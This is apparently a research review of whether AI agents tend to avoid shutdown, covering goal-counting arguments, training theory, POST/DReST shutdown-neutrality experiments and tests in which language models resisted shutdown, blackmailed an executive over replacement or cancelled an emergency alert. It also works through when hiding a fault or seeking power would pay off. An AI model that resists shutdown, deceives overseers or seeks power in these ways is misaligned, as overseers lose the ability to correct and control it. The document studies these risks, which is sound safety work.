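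Under these conditions, given any two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. Their expected utilities are symmetric around the same mean, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds when comparing accepting shutdown with any particular plan for avoiding it. It doesn't contradict the simple count, because shutdown can have an even chance against each of nine plans and still have only a small chance of being better than all of them.

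Gallow finds that when an agent has three or more acts to choose from, those that leave less to chance are more likely to be best by its goals. Good and bad worlds tend to cancel out in an act with many possible results, so its expected utility is usually closer to the mean than that of an act with a known result. Suppose that one act leads to a known world, and two others could each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. If the values follow a normal distribution, the act with the known result is best for about 40 per cent of goals and each of the others for about 30 per cent. The act with the known result is also the most likely to be worst. This bias towards leaving less to chance may count against survival. Gallow suggests that if the agent is new and disruptive, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

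The agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them, in which case it will certainly choose the first prize. It compares the better of two worlds in which its desires are unchanged with one world in which they have changed. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, it prefers to keep its desires two times out of three.

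Goal preservation matters to survival because retraining, like deletion, can leave an agent unable to act on its present goals. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They argue that rationality about means requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal to pursue. If they are right, a fully rational agent could resist deletion yet let people change its goals. The agents in Gallow's model, by contrast, judge a change beforehand by their present desires. Such an agent has a reason to prevent the change if it expects the altered agent to do worse by those desires, just as it would have a reason to prevent a shutdown.

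### The bias towards later choices

Gallow's third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, which is the effect behind the simple count. In one of his examples, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, only one goal in ten favours taking the first. The bias doesn't depend on how the agent plans. An agent that picks a complete plan and sticks to it will usually wait, because nine of the ten plans begin that way. So will an agent that reconsiders every day, because the best of the nine remaining prizes is probably better than the first.

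Survival normally gives an agent more choices, but in Gallow's game of Russian roulette the safe option leaves the agent with no further choices. Suppose the game allows at most two rounds, and the value of each possible ending is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. About 63 per cent of goals then favour playing the first round, despite the one-in-six chance of death. Some of those goals rate death highly, but slightly more than half of goals would favour playing even if every goal gave death the lowest possible value.

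That surprising result depends on treating surviving after no rounds, one round or two as separate outcomes with unrelated values. An agent that wants paperclips, and expects to make as many after two rounds as after none, would take the safe option at once. We also learn little from the game about an ordinary shutdown, which takes away the agent's later choices.

A more serious objection to Gallow is that his examples include none of the acts Bostrom had in mind, such as acquiring resources or better technology. These acts help an agent get whatever it wants later, but that advantage is hard to see if we compare complete plans two at a time. An agent with random desires may be equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair. But if most of the best plans begin by improving the agent's technology, the agent will probably do that.

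Suppose an agent can build a tool before choosing which of three results to aim for. It has the same three choices with or without the tool. With the tool, it always gets the result it chooses. Without it, the agent gets that result half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Gallow assumes that the values of the worlds with the tool are unrelated to the values of those without it. Even then, about 78 per cent of goals favour building the tool if each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent cares only about which of the three results it gets, every goal favours building the tool except those that are indifferent among all three.

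Gallow could accept these figures, because in his terms the tool leaves less to chance. But he doubts that new technology generally does this, since its results are often hard to predict. Similarly, an agent gains much more from continuing to run if it can steer events reliably than if its interventions have unpredictable results.

### How the answer depends on the power within reach

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about how we draw the goal. He allows the utilities of different outcomes to be related. He requires only that swapping utilities between outcomes never changes a goal's probability, that every range of utility functions has some chance of occurring, and that there is no chance that the agent is indifferent to everything. He measures power by the set of *lotteries* an agent can choose from, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes.

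An agent with a random goal is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers every lottery the second does and some extra ones. It will choose the first with probability 1 if, starting from any lottery in the second, the first always lets it shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. The tool in the last example meets this condition if the agent cares only about the three results. When the two positions involve different outcomes, Tarsney compares their lotteries by relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. If the first position's lotteries include a relabelled copy of the second's, the agent is at least as likely to choose the first.

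Survival fits this framework well. Once an agent is dead, it can't affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. If it stays alive, it could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would also have other options. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised. Doing nothing while running is different from shutdown if a successor can start only when the agent stops, or if people would worry about an idle machine. He also says that survival will typically improve an agent's position in every direction, which seems too strong. A robot that can affect the coffee but not the weather can't shift any probability from rain to sunshine, so a goal that concerns only the weather gives it no reason to survive.

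Gallow thinks the claim that power is useful is uninteresting if power just means the ability to pursue one's ends without drawbacks. He says birthday candles are also useful in that sense, as long as they come without drawbacks. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent will sometimes take risks for power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 in a weak position, 0.9 in a stronger one, and 0 if it tries to reach the stronger position and fails. It should make the attempt if the chance of failure is less than one in three.

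His negative result is that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table compares an agent that is satisfied with any of three outcomes to an agent that is satisfied with only one.

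| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied with only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while the other prefers a better chance of the one good outcome. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict which position a random agent would choose. Tarsney thinks real decisions often have this form, since most acts close off some possibilities and open others. If shutdown would prevent a particular disaster and survival would let the agent pursue a particular success, we may learn very little from counting goals.

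Agents have more reason to seek power when they could make it nearly absolute, meaning that they could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Few goals would be better served without such power, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0.1. An agent that otherwise expects 0.6 should try if its chance of success is above about 56 per cent, while one that otherwise expects 0.95 would need a chance of about 94 per cent. Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what AI agents will do in a world like the present one, where many parties check each other and even the strongest can't hope for absolute power.

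An agent could also intrinsically dislike seeking power or resisting shutdown. Tarsney accepts that this would prevent us from being certain what the agent would choose. But he argues that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should consider such a dislike no more likely than a liking for the same acts, so agents might still choose power more often than not.

### Better for the goal than what?

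These counts compare survival with one particular alternative. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the choice of alternative matters more than people tend to notice. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. It seems natural to say that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but whether it does depends on which alternative the act is compared with.

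Suppose a job applicant will get the job if he writes to either the department's chair or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees him the job without making it any more likely than it would otherwise be. Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only compared with some other act. Writing to the chair promotes the applicant's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would reject him, but not compared with writing to the dean.

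A reason that sounds frightening can be harmless if the agent is unlikely to face the choice it applies to. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, cooking and eating people would serve his goals better than cooking and eating poison, but his neighbours should worry only if he is likely to face that choice. Sharadin makes the same point about AI systems and resources. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme amounts of resources is better than acquiring none, but agents will rarely have only those two options. It would be worrying if extreme amounts were also better than moderate ones, but for many goals they are not. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

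Sharadin concentrates on resources, but his argument also applies to survival. A robot with a ten-minute errand does better by running for ten minutes than by stopping now, but running for a century would add nothing. Most goals may favour survival over immediate shutdown, while far fewer favour permanent survival over shutdown when the work is done. An expected-utility calculation already includes the comparison Sharadin asks for, because it compares each available act with the others. His objection therefore applies mainly to arguments that skip that calculation.

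The gum example also leaves out small chances of failure. The shopper might drop his dollar, so a second one would make success very slightly more likely. If an agent cares only about the probability of success and can get more resources or running time without giving anything up, it has some reason to do so, however modest its goal. But that reason is so weak that even a small drawback would outweigh it.

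### An argument that doesn't count goals

*The Veto Variable* answers Gallow by considering any goal that requires the agent to keep operating for some time with its objective unchanged, rather than goals chosen at random. Let X be how much of the goal the agent would achieve if people never intervened, v the probability that they intervene, and L the average loss to the goal when they do. The agent can expect to achieve X − vL. If X is 10, v is 0.2 and L is 5, it expects 9. Halving the probability of intervention raises this to 9.5, whether the goal is to make paperclips or prove theorems.

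The argument holds the average loss, L, fixed, and the paper acknowledges that this matters. If the probability of intervention doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 because milder critics take part, and L falls from 8 to 3, the expected loss drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The argument also relies on the paper's assumption that the agent sees no value in being corrected. The paper concedes that, with all its conditions, the claim is close to being true by definition.

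This is a fair but limited reply to Gallow. An early shutdown would set back a goal of this kind, however common other goals are. But the paper excludes goals that the agent could achieve by delegating the work or by starting a process that no longer needs the agent. It also excludes goals that can't be achieved without people's continued existence and welfare, which are the goals that developers would most want to give an AI system. How often the argument applies therefore still depends on how many real systems have goals outside these groups.

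The paper also acknowledges that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. If an agent can't make intervention less likely without giving up too much, it may prefer to avoid intervention but has no reason to act on that preference.

### What decides the count

The disagreement is over how finely the agent's goal distinguishes between outcomes, how goals are distributed, and which decisions the agent faces. Suppose again that the agent has nine alternatives to shutdown, but its goal now divides outcomes only into good and bad, as the goal of having coffee on a desk does. Survival is then better only if shutdown would be bad and at least one alternative would be good.

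| | Survival is better | Shutdown is better | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome has its own value | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| The same, but protection uses up half the range of values | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Good or bad, with half of outcomes good | 49.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Good or bad, with 90% of outcomes good | 10% | almost 0% | 90% |
| Good or bad, with 10% of outcomes good | 55% | 4% | 41% |

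Many more goals favour survival than shutdown in every row except the second. This fits Turner and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the agent gives up nothing to keep its options open. But in the fourth row, nine goals in ten give the agent no reason to prefer either outcome. The claim that more goals favour survival than shutdown is therefore much weaker than the claim that most goals favour survival.

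The stronger claim holds only for goals that rank many of an agent's possible futures differently and that shutdown would rarely satisfy equally well. Open-ended goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, meet this condition, but a single errand usually doesn't. Gallow's finding of even odds between any two acts depends on treating every complete world as a separate outcome whose value is unrelated to that of any other. If similar worlds have similar values, as they do for someone who counts only paperclips, gaining more control over events gives an agent a larger advantage than his model implies.

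These results also hold only for certain kinds of decision. Turner and colleagues assume that the options open to an agent that keeps running include a copy of whatever shutdown offers, and Tarsney assumes that a surviving agent can get the result of shutdown by doing nothing. Both assumptions are reasonable for an agent that can protect itself easily and has no better successor. Neither is much help when protection takes a lot of resources or is likely to provoke people.

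Thorstad's case depends mostly on training making dangerous goals rare, however many are possible. His opponents' case requires training to leave the goal close to a random draw, or at least to produce long-running goals that human intervention would set back. We can't determine which is true by counting possible goals.

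## How training could produce or prevent a tendency to avoid shutdown

An AI system's goals depend on what its training rewarded and what it learned from those rewards. Training could give a system a tendency to preserve itself in at least three ways, and how the tendency arose would affect what the system does once survival no longer helps with its task.

### Three ways to learn survival

In the classic argument, training gives a system a goal, and the system avoids shutdown because it infers through planning that shutdown would set the goal back. This can happen even if it was never rewarded for surviving. Such a system should stop protecting itself when shutdown would no longer set the goal back.

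A system may also come to value a useful step for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* traces this to a common way of learning a reward function from people's choices. This method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes that they choose the clip containing more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, for example, she may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. The paper proves that if each clip covers a single step and there is unlimited data, the learned reward for a situation reflects its long-term promise rather than its worth in itself. This confusion doesn't depend on how often the system earns a reward for the useful step.

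Even a small error of this kind can ruin a system's behaviour. Suppose a robot waits about 100 steps for an order, spends one step setting up, for a reward of −1, and then spends one step making a delivery, for a reward of 100. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for setting up is 2 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, the robot can earn 2 per step by setting up forever, but only 1 per step by working normally. It therefore never delivers anything, and its true reward is −1 per step.

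The paper describes something similar in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent had to climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level, but it also received learned rewards for getting close. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely because finishing would have ended the game and its rewards. The agent didn't need a concept of shutdown to keep its game going. The paper also gives a hypothetical example in which a system collects rewards for steps towards a shutdown that never comes. A system with this problem would keep running after finishing its task, as long as it could repeat the rewarded step.

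The third possibility is that language models imitate the human writing they learn from, in which characters who face death often plead, bargain or fight back. An essay on the website Human Progress uses this to explain a test in which the language model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its replacement. According to the essay, the model was continuing a story whose details all pointed towards blackmail, including colleagues who wrote about its replacement as if a friend were about to die. If so, a model might beg to stay on when it has nothing left to do, but accept shutdown halfway through a task if the scene resembles a routine software update. This explanation is plausible, but the essay reports no experiment that separates imitation from planning. One could change the story while keeping what the model stands to lose the same, and then do the reverse.

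| Source of the tendency | Behaviour when survival no longer helps the task | What should weaken the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Planning towards a goal | Accepts shutdown | A smaller stake, or less effective protection |
| A means that has become an end | Keeps running while it can repeat the rewarded step | A corrected reward function |
| Imitation of human text | Depends on the scene | A different scene, or different training text |

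### Goals that fit the training data

To predict what a planning system will do, we need to know which goal it has learned, but several goals may fit its training equally well. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) illustrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

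Krakovna and Kramar consider all the reward functions that would make an agent's behaviour in training optimal, and assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of them. The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. In training, it never encountered the shutdown state or any of the states it could reach by carrying on, so its training doesn't limit how much reward the learned function assigns to them.

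The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the learned goal gives a one-time reward of 5 for shutdown and a reward of 1 for each visit to another state. The agent can keep returning to that state, and after discounting, its visits count as three. Shutdown is worth 5 and carrying on is worth 3, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 3 × 5 = 15, so the agent carries on. The swap changes nothing that the agent encountered in training, so the new goal fits the training just as well and is equally likely. If there are n such recurring states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, and no two goals share a counterpart. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is half with one recurring state and 90 per cent with nine.

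A recurring state counts only if the agent's discount factor, γ, is high enough for the discounted visits to add up to more than one. If the agent reaches the state on its third step and then stays there, γ must be above about 0.62.

Krakovna and Kramar's result also depends on how their model handles rewards. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that shuts down keeps receiving the reward for the shutdown state, but in Krakovna and Kramar's it receives that reward only once. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a recurring state whose reward counts ten times, and the rewards for the two states are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then 95 per cent of goals favour avoiding shutdown, well above the half that the result guarantees. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative. If the rewards instead lay between −1 and 0, 95 per cent of goals would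 favour shutdown, because one penalty is usually better than ten. As with AIXI, shifting the reward scale can reverse the agent's preference.

*The Veto Variable* points out that this is a proof about agents that learn a goal compatible with their training, not an experiment on trained systems. It also cites Turner's own warning that trained systems do not optimise reward. Krakovna and Kramar list their main assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all, and call for research into how likely they are to hold.

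Thorstad rejects the assumption that all goals compatible with a system's training are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if he has never seen one before. But if his goals were drawn at random from those that fit his experience, he would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake, and even less likely if he could also use it to scare children. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems learn general features of situations, such as theft and danger, and apply them to new cases. They may also infer from past cases that they should honour a request to shut down.

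This objection greatly weakens the numerical result. Suppose training treats shutdown like other requests, and so makes a goal that favours shutdown 100 times as likely as each of its nine swapped partners. The probability of avoiding shutdown then falls from 90 per cent to about 8 per cent.

However, a system can generalise from similar cases and still get the wrong answer. The CoinRun agent learned a behaviour that carried over to new levels, but it wasn't the one its trainers intended. A system that has learned to get around every obstacle to finishing its work might treat a shutdown command as another obstacle. Krakovna and Kramar's result therefore still shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with very different attitudes to shutdown, but it doesn't establish how likely each attitude is. Thorstad accepts the related concern that current training may include too little experience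 with shutdown requests.

### Tendencies that training never tests

Training arguably can't correct a tendency that it never gives the system a chance to show. In the earlier warehouse example, while the control panel affected only the lights, the robot that valued its own survival packed boxes just like the one that didn't. Both would have earned the same rewards, so training on those rewards couldn't have distinguished them. Krakovna and Kramar rely on the same fact when they swap rewards that the agent never received in training.

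*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a very capable system with the wrong goals may behave well during training, even when it has opportunities to misbehave, because it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earns then reinforce the goals that led it to seek them. Once it detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly. If this is right, adding shutdown requests to the training may not help, because a system that recognises it is being trained could comply only until training ends. The argument is a prediction about future systems, and the paper presents part of it as speculation.

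CoinRun provides some evidence for the more modest argument. The agent received accurate feedback throughout training, but this couldn't correct its goal because the coin was always at the end of the level.

Training might still correct a tendency that developers haven't tested for, because training on one kind of choice can change how a system makes another. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in language models that were trained on simple choices about shutdown and then tested on more complicated ones. But without a test for the tendency, developers don't know whether training has weakened it, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

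### Natural selection and conditional goals

The Human Progress essay gives a reason to doubt that AI systems will acquire a general drive to survive. It argues that living things have such drives because of natural selection, and that people mistakenly project them onto machines. Developers choose which AI systems to keep, much as breeders choose domestic animals, and they can favour obedient ones. They can also design a system to pursue a task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. The essay suggests also setting a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. It makes an exception for systems that copy themselves and compete without human supervision, since natural selection could then favour those that resist being turned off.

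The instrumental argument doesn't rely on natural selection, though natural selection may explain why people fear death. Omohundro's chess robot has no evolutionary history, and it resists its owner because it can't win games while unplugged. The essay offers ordinary chess programs as a counterexample, since none of them resists when someone turns it off just before checkmate. But these programs don't represent their off-switches and have no way to protect them, so they wouldn't resist even if the instrumental argument is correct.

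Conditional goals are a more promising answer, though the exact condition matters. Suppose a robot values each delivery it makes while it has permission to run. Its owner plans to withdraw permission at noon because of a fault. The robot will have made five deliveries by then, but it could make ten by evening if it kept its permission, so it has a reason to keep it, perhaps by hiding the fault.

The zero-reward rule will deter the robot from hiding the fault only if the robot is likely enough to be caught. If the probability of being caught is d, hiding the fault is worth 10(1 − d) and being honest is worth 5, so hiding it gives a higher expected reward whenever d is below 0.5. If the owner would stop an honest robot after a single delivery, that threshold rises to 0.9. Limiting the goal to deliveries before noon would avoid this particular problem, but the robot would still have a reason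 to avoid being shut down before then.

The essay is right that intelligence doesn't inevitably bring a drive to survive. However, developers who train a system can't write a condition directly into its goals. They can reward behaviour that meets the condition, but the system may learn a different goal that earns the same rewards, as happened in CoinRun.

### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

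Thornley proposes training agents to meet a much simpler condition, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

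A POST agent that can choose its trajectory directly therefore picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length. In practice, an agent's actions usually affect only the odds of each length. Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions together imply what he calls *Neutrality*, which means roughly that the agent never gives anything up to make some lengths more likely than others. Under the earlier rule for when protection is worthwhile, a neutral agent acts as if the protective effect were always zero, so it won't protect itself if doing so requires even a small sacrifice.

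To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and his collaborators use a reward function called DReST, short for *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*. The agent plays the same game repeatedly. Its reward in each round depends on what fraction it collects of the coins available in a run of the length it chose, so a longer run doesn't earn more just because it offers more coins. The reward also shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. If each repetition multiplies the reward by 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once, a perfect long run will now earn 0.81 times as much as a perfect short one. Because the agent can't tell one round from another, it doesn't know which lengths it has already chosen, so it does best by choosing each length with equal probability.

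In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tested DReST on simple agents in *gridworlds*, where an agent moves from square to square. These agents learned to vary the length of their runs and collect coins effectively. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural-network agents and tested them on unfamiliar grids. In one example, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it moves onto a button that gives it a third. The most valuable coin it can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An ideal POST agent presses the button half the time and always collects the best coin for the length it chose.

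*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports two scores. Usefulness is the fraction of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. An agent that chose one length just under 80 per cent of the time would score about 0.75. On new grids, the DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness and 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality, depending on the learning algorithm. They were 11 or 18 per cent more useful there than agents with an ordinary reward function, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice helped to prevent overfitting, which is when a system learns details of its training examples that don't apply elsewhere.

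### The price of indifference

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a serious loss of performance. In the example grid, the ideal POST agent collects coins worth 3 on average, while an agent that always presses the button collects 4. If the coin in the longer run were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. He compares the POST agent to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that in either case he would be better off if he hadn't paid his taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the POST agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and suggests that developers may accept it unnecessarily if they misjudge why systems resist shutdown.

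Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But an agent that scored well on that measure would have to prefer longer runs, and they think such agents are liable to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, a claim that Cullen and colleagues plan to test. For example, if a neutral agent acts as if it has a fixed 50 per cent chance of running tomorrow, it will give up 1 unit today to gain 3 tomorrow, because half of 3 is more than 1, but it won't give up anything to improve its chance of running tomorrow.

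Thorstad is right about the gridworlds, where running longer is harmless and nobody has asked the agent to stop. The loss may be smaller when people decide how long a system should run, since they can extend a useful run themselves. But a neutral agent could still be reckless, as Thornley accepts. For example, it could steal money for its user even if this made people much more likely to shut it down.

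### Results with language models

Cullen and colleagues also used DReST to fine-tune two small, openly available language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt offered four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. On new tasks, the probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5 per cent for Qwen and 79 per cent for Llama to close to 50 per cent for both. The trained models almost never chose a bad run.

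The researchers then tested the models on 500 prompts of a kind not used in training. Each prompt offered a way to make a longer run more likely, but taking it would lower the score for a run of any given length. Accepting would still raise the expected score, because longer runs scored more, but a neutral agent should refuse. On average, Qwen's probability of accepting fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23.

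This is evidence that training can change choices about shutdown that it doesn't directly test, though the models still accepted a substantial share of the time. Llama also became less likely to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length, which Neutrality doesn't require. It may partly have learned to avoid that type of option regardless of the effect on its score. The researchers also measured only the probabilities that the models gave to labelled answers, so the test didn't involve protecting a real running process. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers explicitly told a smaller Llama model that it could influence a human overseer. Training reduced how often the model chose to do so from 91 to 47 per cent.

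Neutrality also doesn't rule out self-protection that requires no sacrifice. When the trained Qwen model could influence shutdown without giving anything up, it was close to indifferent about doing so. Thornley expects that resistance would almost always take some time or computing power in practice, which would be enough to deter a perfectly neutral agent. But a POST agent might create other agents to help with its work, and according to the discussion accompanying *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, POST alone doesn't guarantee that they would accept shutdown. Exact copies would share the original agent's neutrality, while different agents would probably need their own training, which people might notice.

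Cullen and colleagues intend POST as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals. It can work only if it is easier to train reliably than the right goals are. Thornley thinks it will be, because developers can easily observe the length of a run and reward it accurately, but have much more difficulty judging whether an agent has done what people want. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and alternative conditions carry over to new situations.

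## How language models behave when told they will be shut down or replaced

Cullen and colleagues looked only at labelled answers, but other researchers have given language models tools or a decision to make, told them they would be shut down or replaced, and recorded what they did. Some models resisted in nearly every run and others in almost none.

The resistance has four main explanations. A model may be trying to finish its task. It may be disposed to preserve itself regardless of the task. It may be playing a role suggested by the story. Or its instructions may be unclear about whether it should finish the task or accept the shutdown.

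### Interrupting a list of maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent research group, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's summary of their 2026 paper, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

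The researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but only 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Chin gives a very different figure for Grok 4, about 90 per cent under the strongest instruction. The two accounts may describe different versions of the experiment. Thorstad's figures are for tests with the instruction in the user's message. BlueDot Impact, which published a small replication on its blog, notes that models resisted more when the instruction was instead in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions.

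The rule for protection roughly predicts that models will resist when they have no instruction about shutdown. They had unfinished work, so they had a stake in continuing, and resisting took little effort. But the experiment doesn't show that they reasoned this way. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran their own version in 2025 to find out why models resisted. They used a stricter measure, counting Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which meant accepting the shutdown. It did this in 7 per cent of runs without any instruction about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when the user's message told it to allow one. When the message also made clear that shutdown took priority, and that complying meant asking for the next problem, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. Thorstad notes that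 resistance stayed at zero when the researchers added that the model would be wiped and replaced.

In another version, the shutdown message arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every run, even though the researchers used the original, less clear instructions. This is a fairly direct test of the theory, because a model trying only to complete its task has no reason to keep running after submitting its answers.

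The result is evidence against a strong survival disposition in these models, at least in this setting. It doesn't show whether models interfere with shutdown to complete the task or because their instructions are unclear, since a model that has finished its work has neither a task to protect nor conflicting instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda favour unclear instructions as the explanation. When Gemini had no instruction about shutdown, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the runs where it failed to comply. When the user had told it to allow a shutdown, it failed less often, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89 per cent of the failures. A model that interprets the warning as a puzzle may interfere with the shutdown to do what the user appears to want.

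However, a model that obeys a clear order may still have a reason to resist. It may treat staying on as useful for the task but give more weight to the order. In that case, clearer instructions outweigh the incentive without removing it, and the model might resist again if the task were more valuable.

BlueDot Impact's replication tested only o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in the original study. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted. If a model never resists in 100 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and after 1,000 runs without resistance it could still be about 0.3 per cent. Either rate would matter for a system that people shut down thousands of times a day.

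Palisade also varied how permanent the shutdown was. Chin reports that models resisted more when told that nobody would ever run them again. Even a model that cares only about finishing the problems has more reason to resist a permanent shutdown, because after a temporary one it can hope to finish them later. The result is therefore not clear evidence that models value survival for its own sake. Palisade suggests that training on maths and coding, which rewards correct final answers, may have taught models to work around obstacles.

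### Replacement and blackmail

Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair in a test from a 2025 study of sixteen models by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. Each model had an ordinary business task and learned from a fictional company's emails that the executive planned to shut it down later that day. VentureBeat reports that leading models used blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of runs when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between their goal and the company's. The Decoder reports rates of 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

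In the more revealing version of the experiment, the model's goals did not conflict with the company's. The company was replacing the model only to get better performance, and according to the emails, the new model had the same goals. Many models still chose blackmail, although an agent that cared only about those goals and believed the emails should have welcomed a better successor, because staying in place would have served the goals less well.

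The models often rejected the premise. The Decoder lists distrust of the replacement, doubts about the management's honesty and a belief that the model's survival was in the company's interest. Omohundro expected agents to have such doubts, and a model that really doubts its successor has a reason to keep itself running. Other models wrote that self-preservation was critical, which is consistent with a separate disposition to survive but also with playing a character in a thriller. Lynch and colleagues thought the behavior probably came from a combination of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

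Critics object that the scenarios are contrived, and Lynch and colleagues largely agree. Fortune (2025) quotes them as saying that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. In an extreme version, a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Fortune reports that most models cancelled the alert when they faced both a goal conflict and replacement, and that Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived".

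Lynch, one of the researchers, says in a post quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that he went through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. But he also says that the prompts then worked on every other frontier model the team tried, without being tuned for those models.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, counts the study as weak evidence of self-preservation. Some models reasoned about their value to the organisation, not about their own survival, and the harmful act was the only one that preserved the goal. The test may therefore have measured problem-solving more than self-preservation. The review adds that the study covered only sudden threats, not quieter precautions such as gathering resources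 or hiding abilities.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers later examined earlier findings of blackmail and other covert resistance to shutdown, and attributed them largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk dropped to almost nothing, and businesses almost never use it in real prompts. The task explanation predicts this result, since a model that cares less about its goal has less reason to resist being shut down. But the result is also compatible with unclear instructions, since stressing the goal may tell a model that the goal comes before everything else, including the wishes of the people who want to shut it down.

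### Developers' later tests

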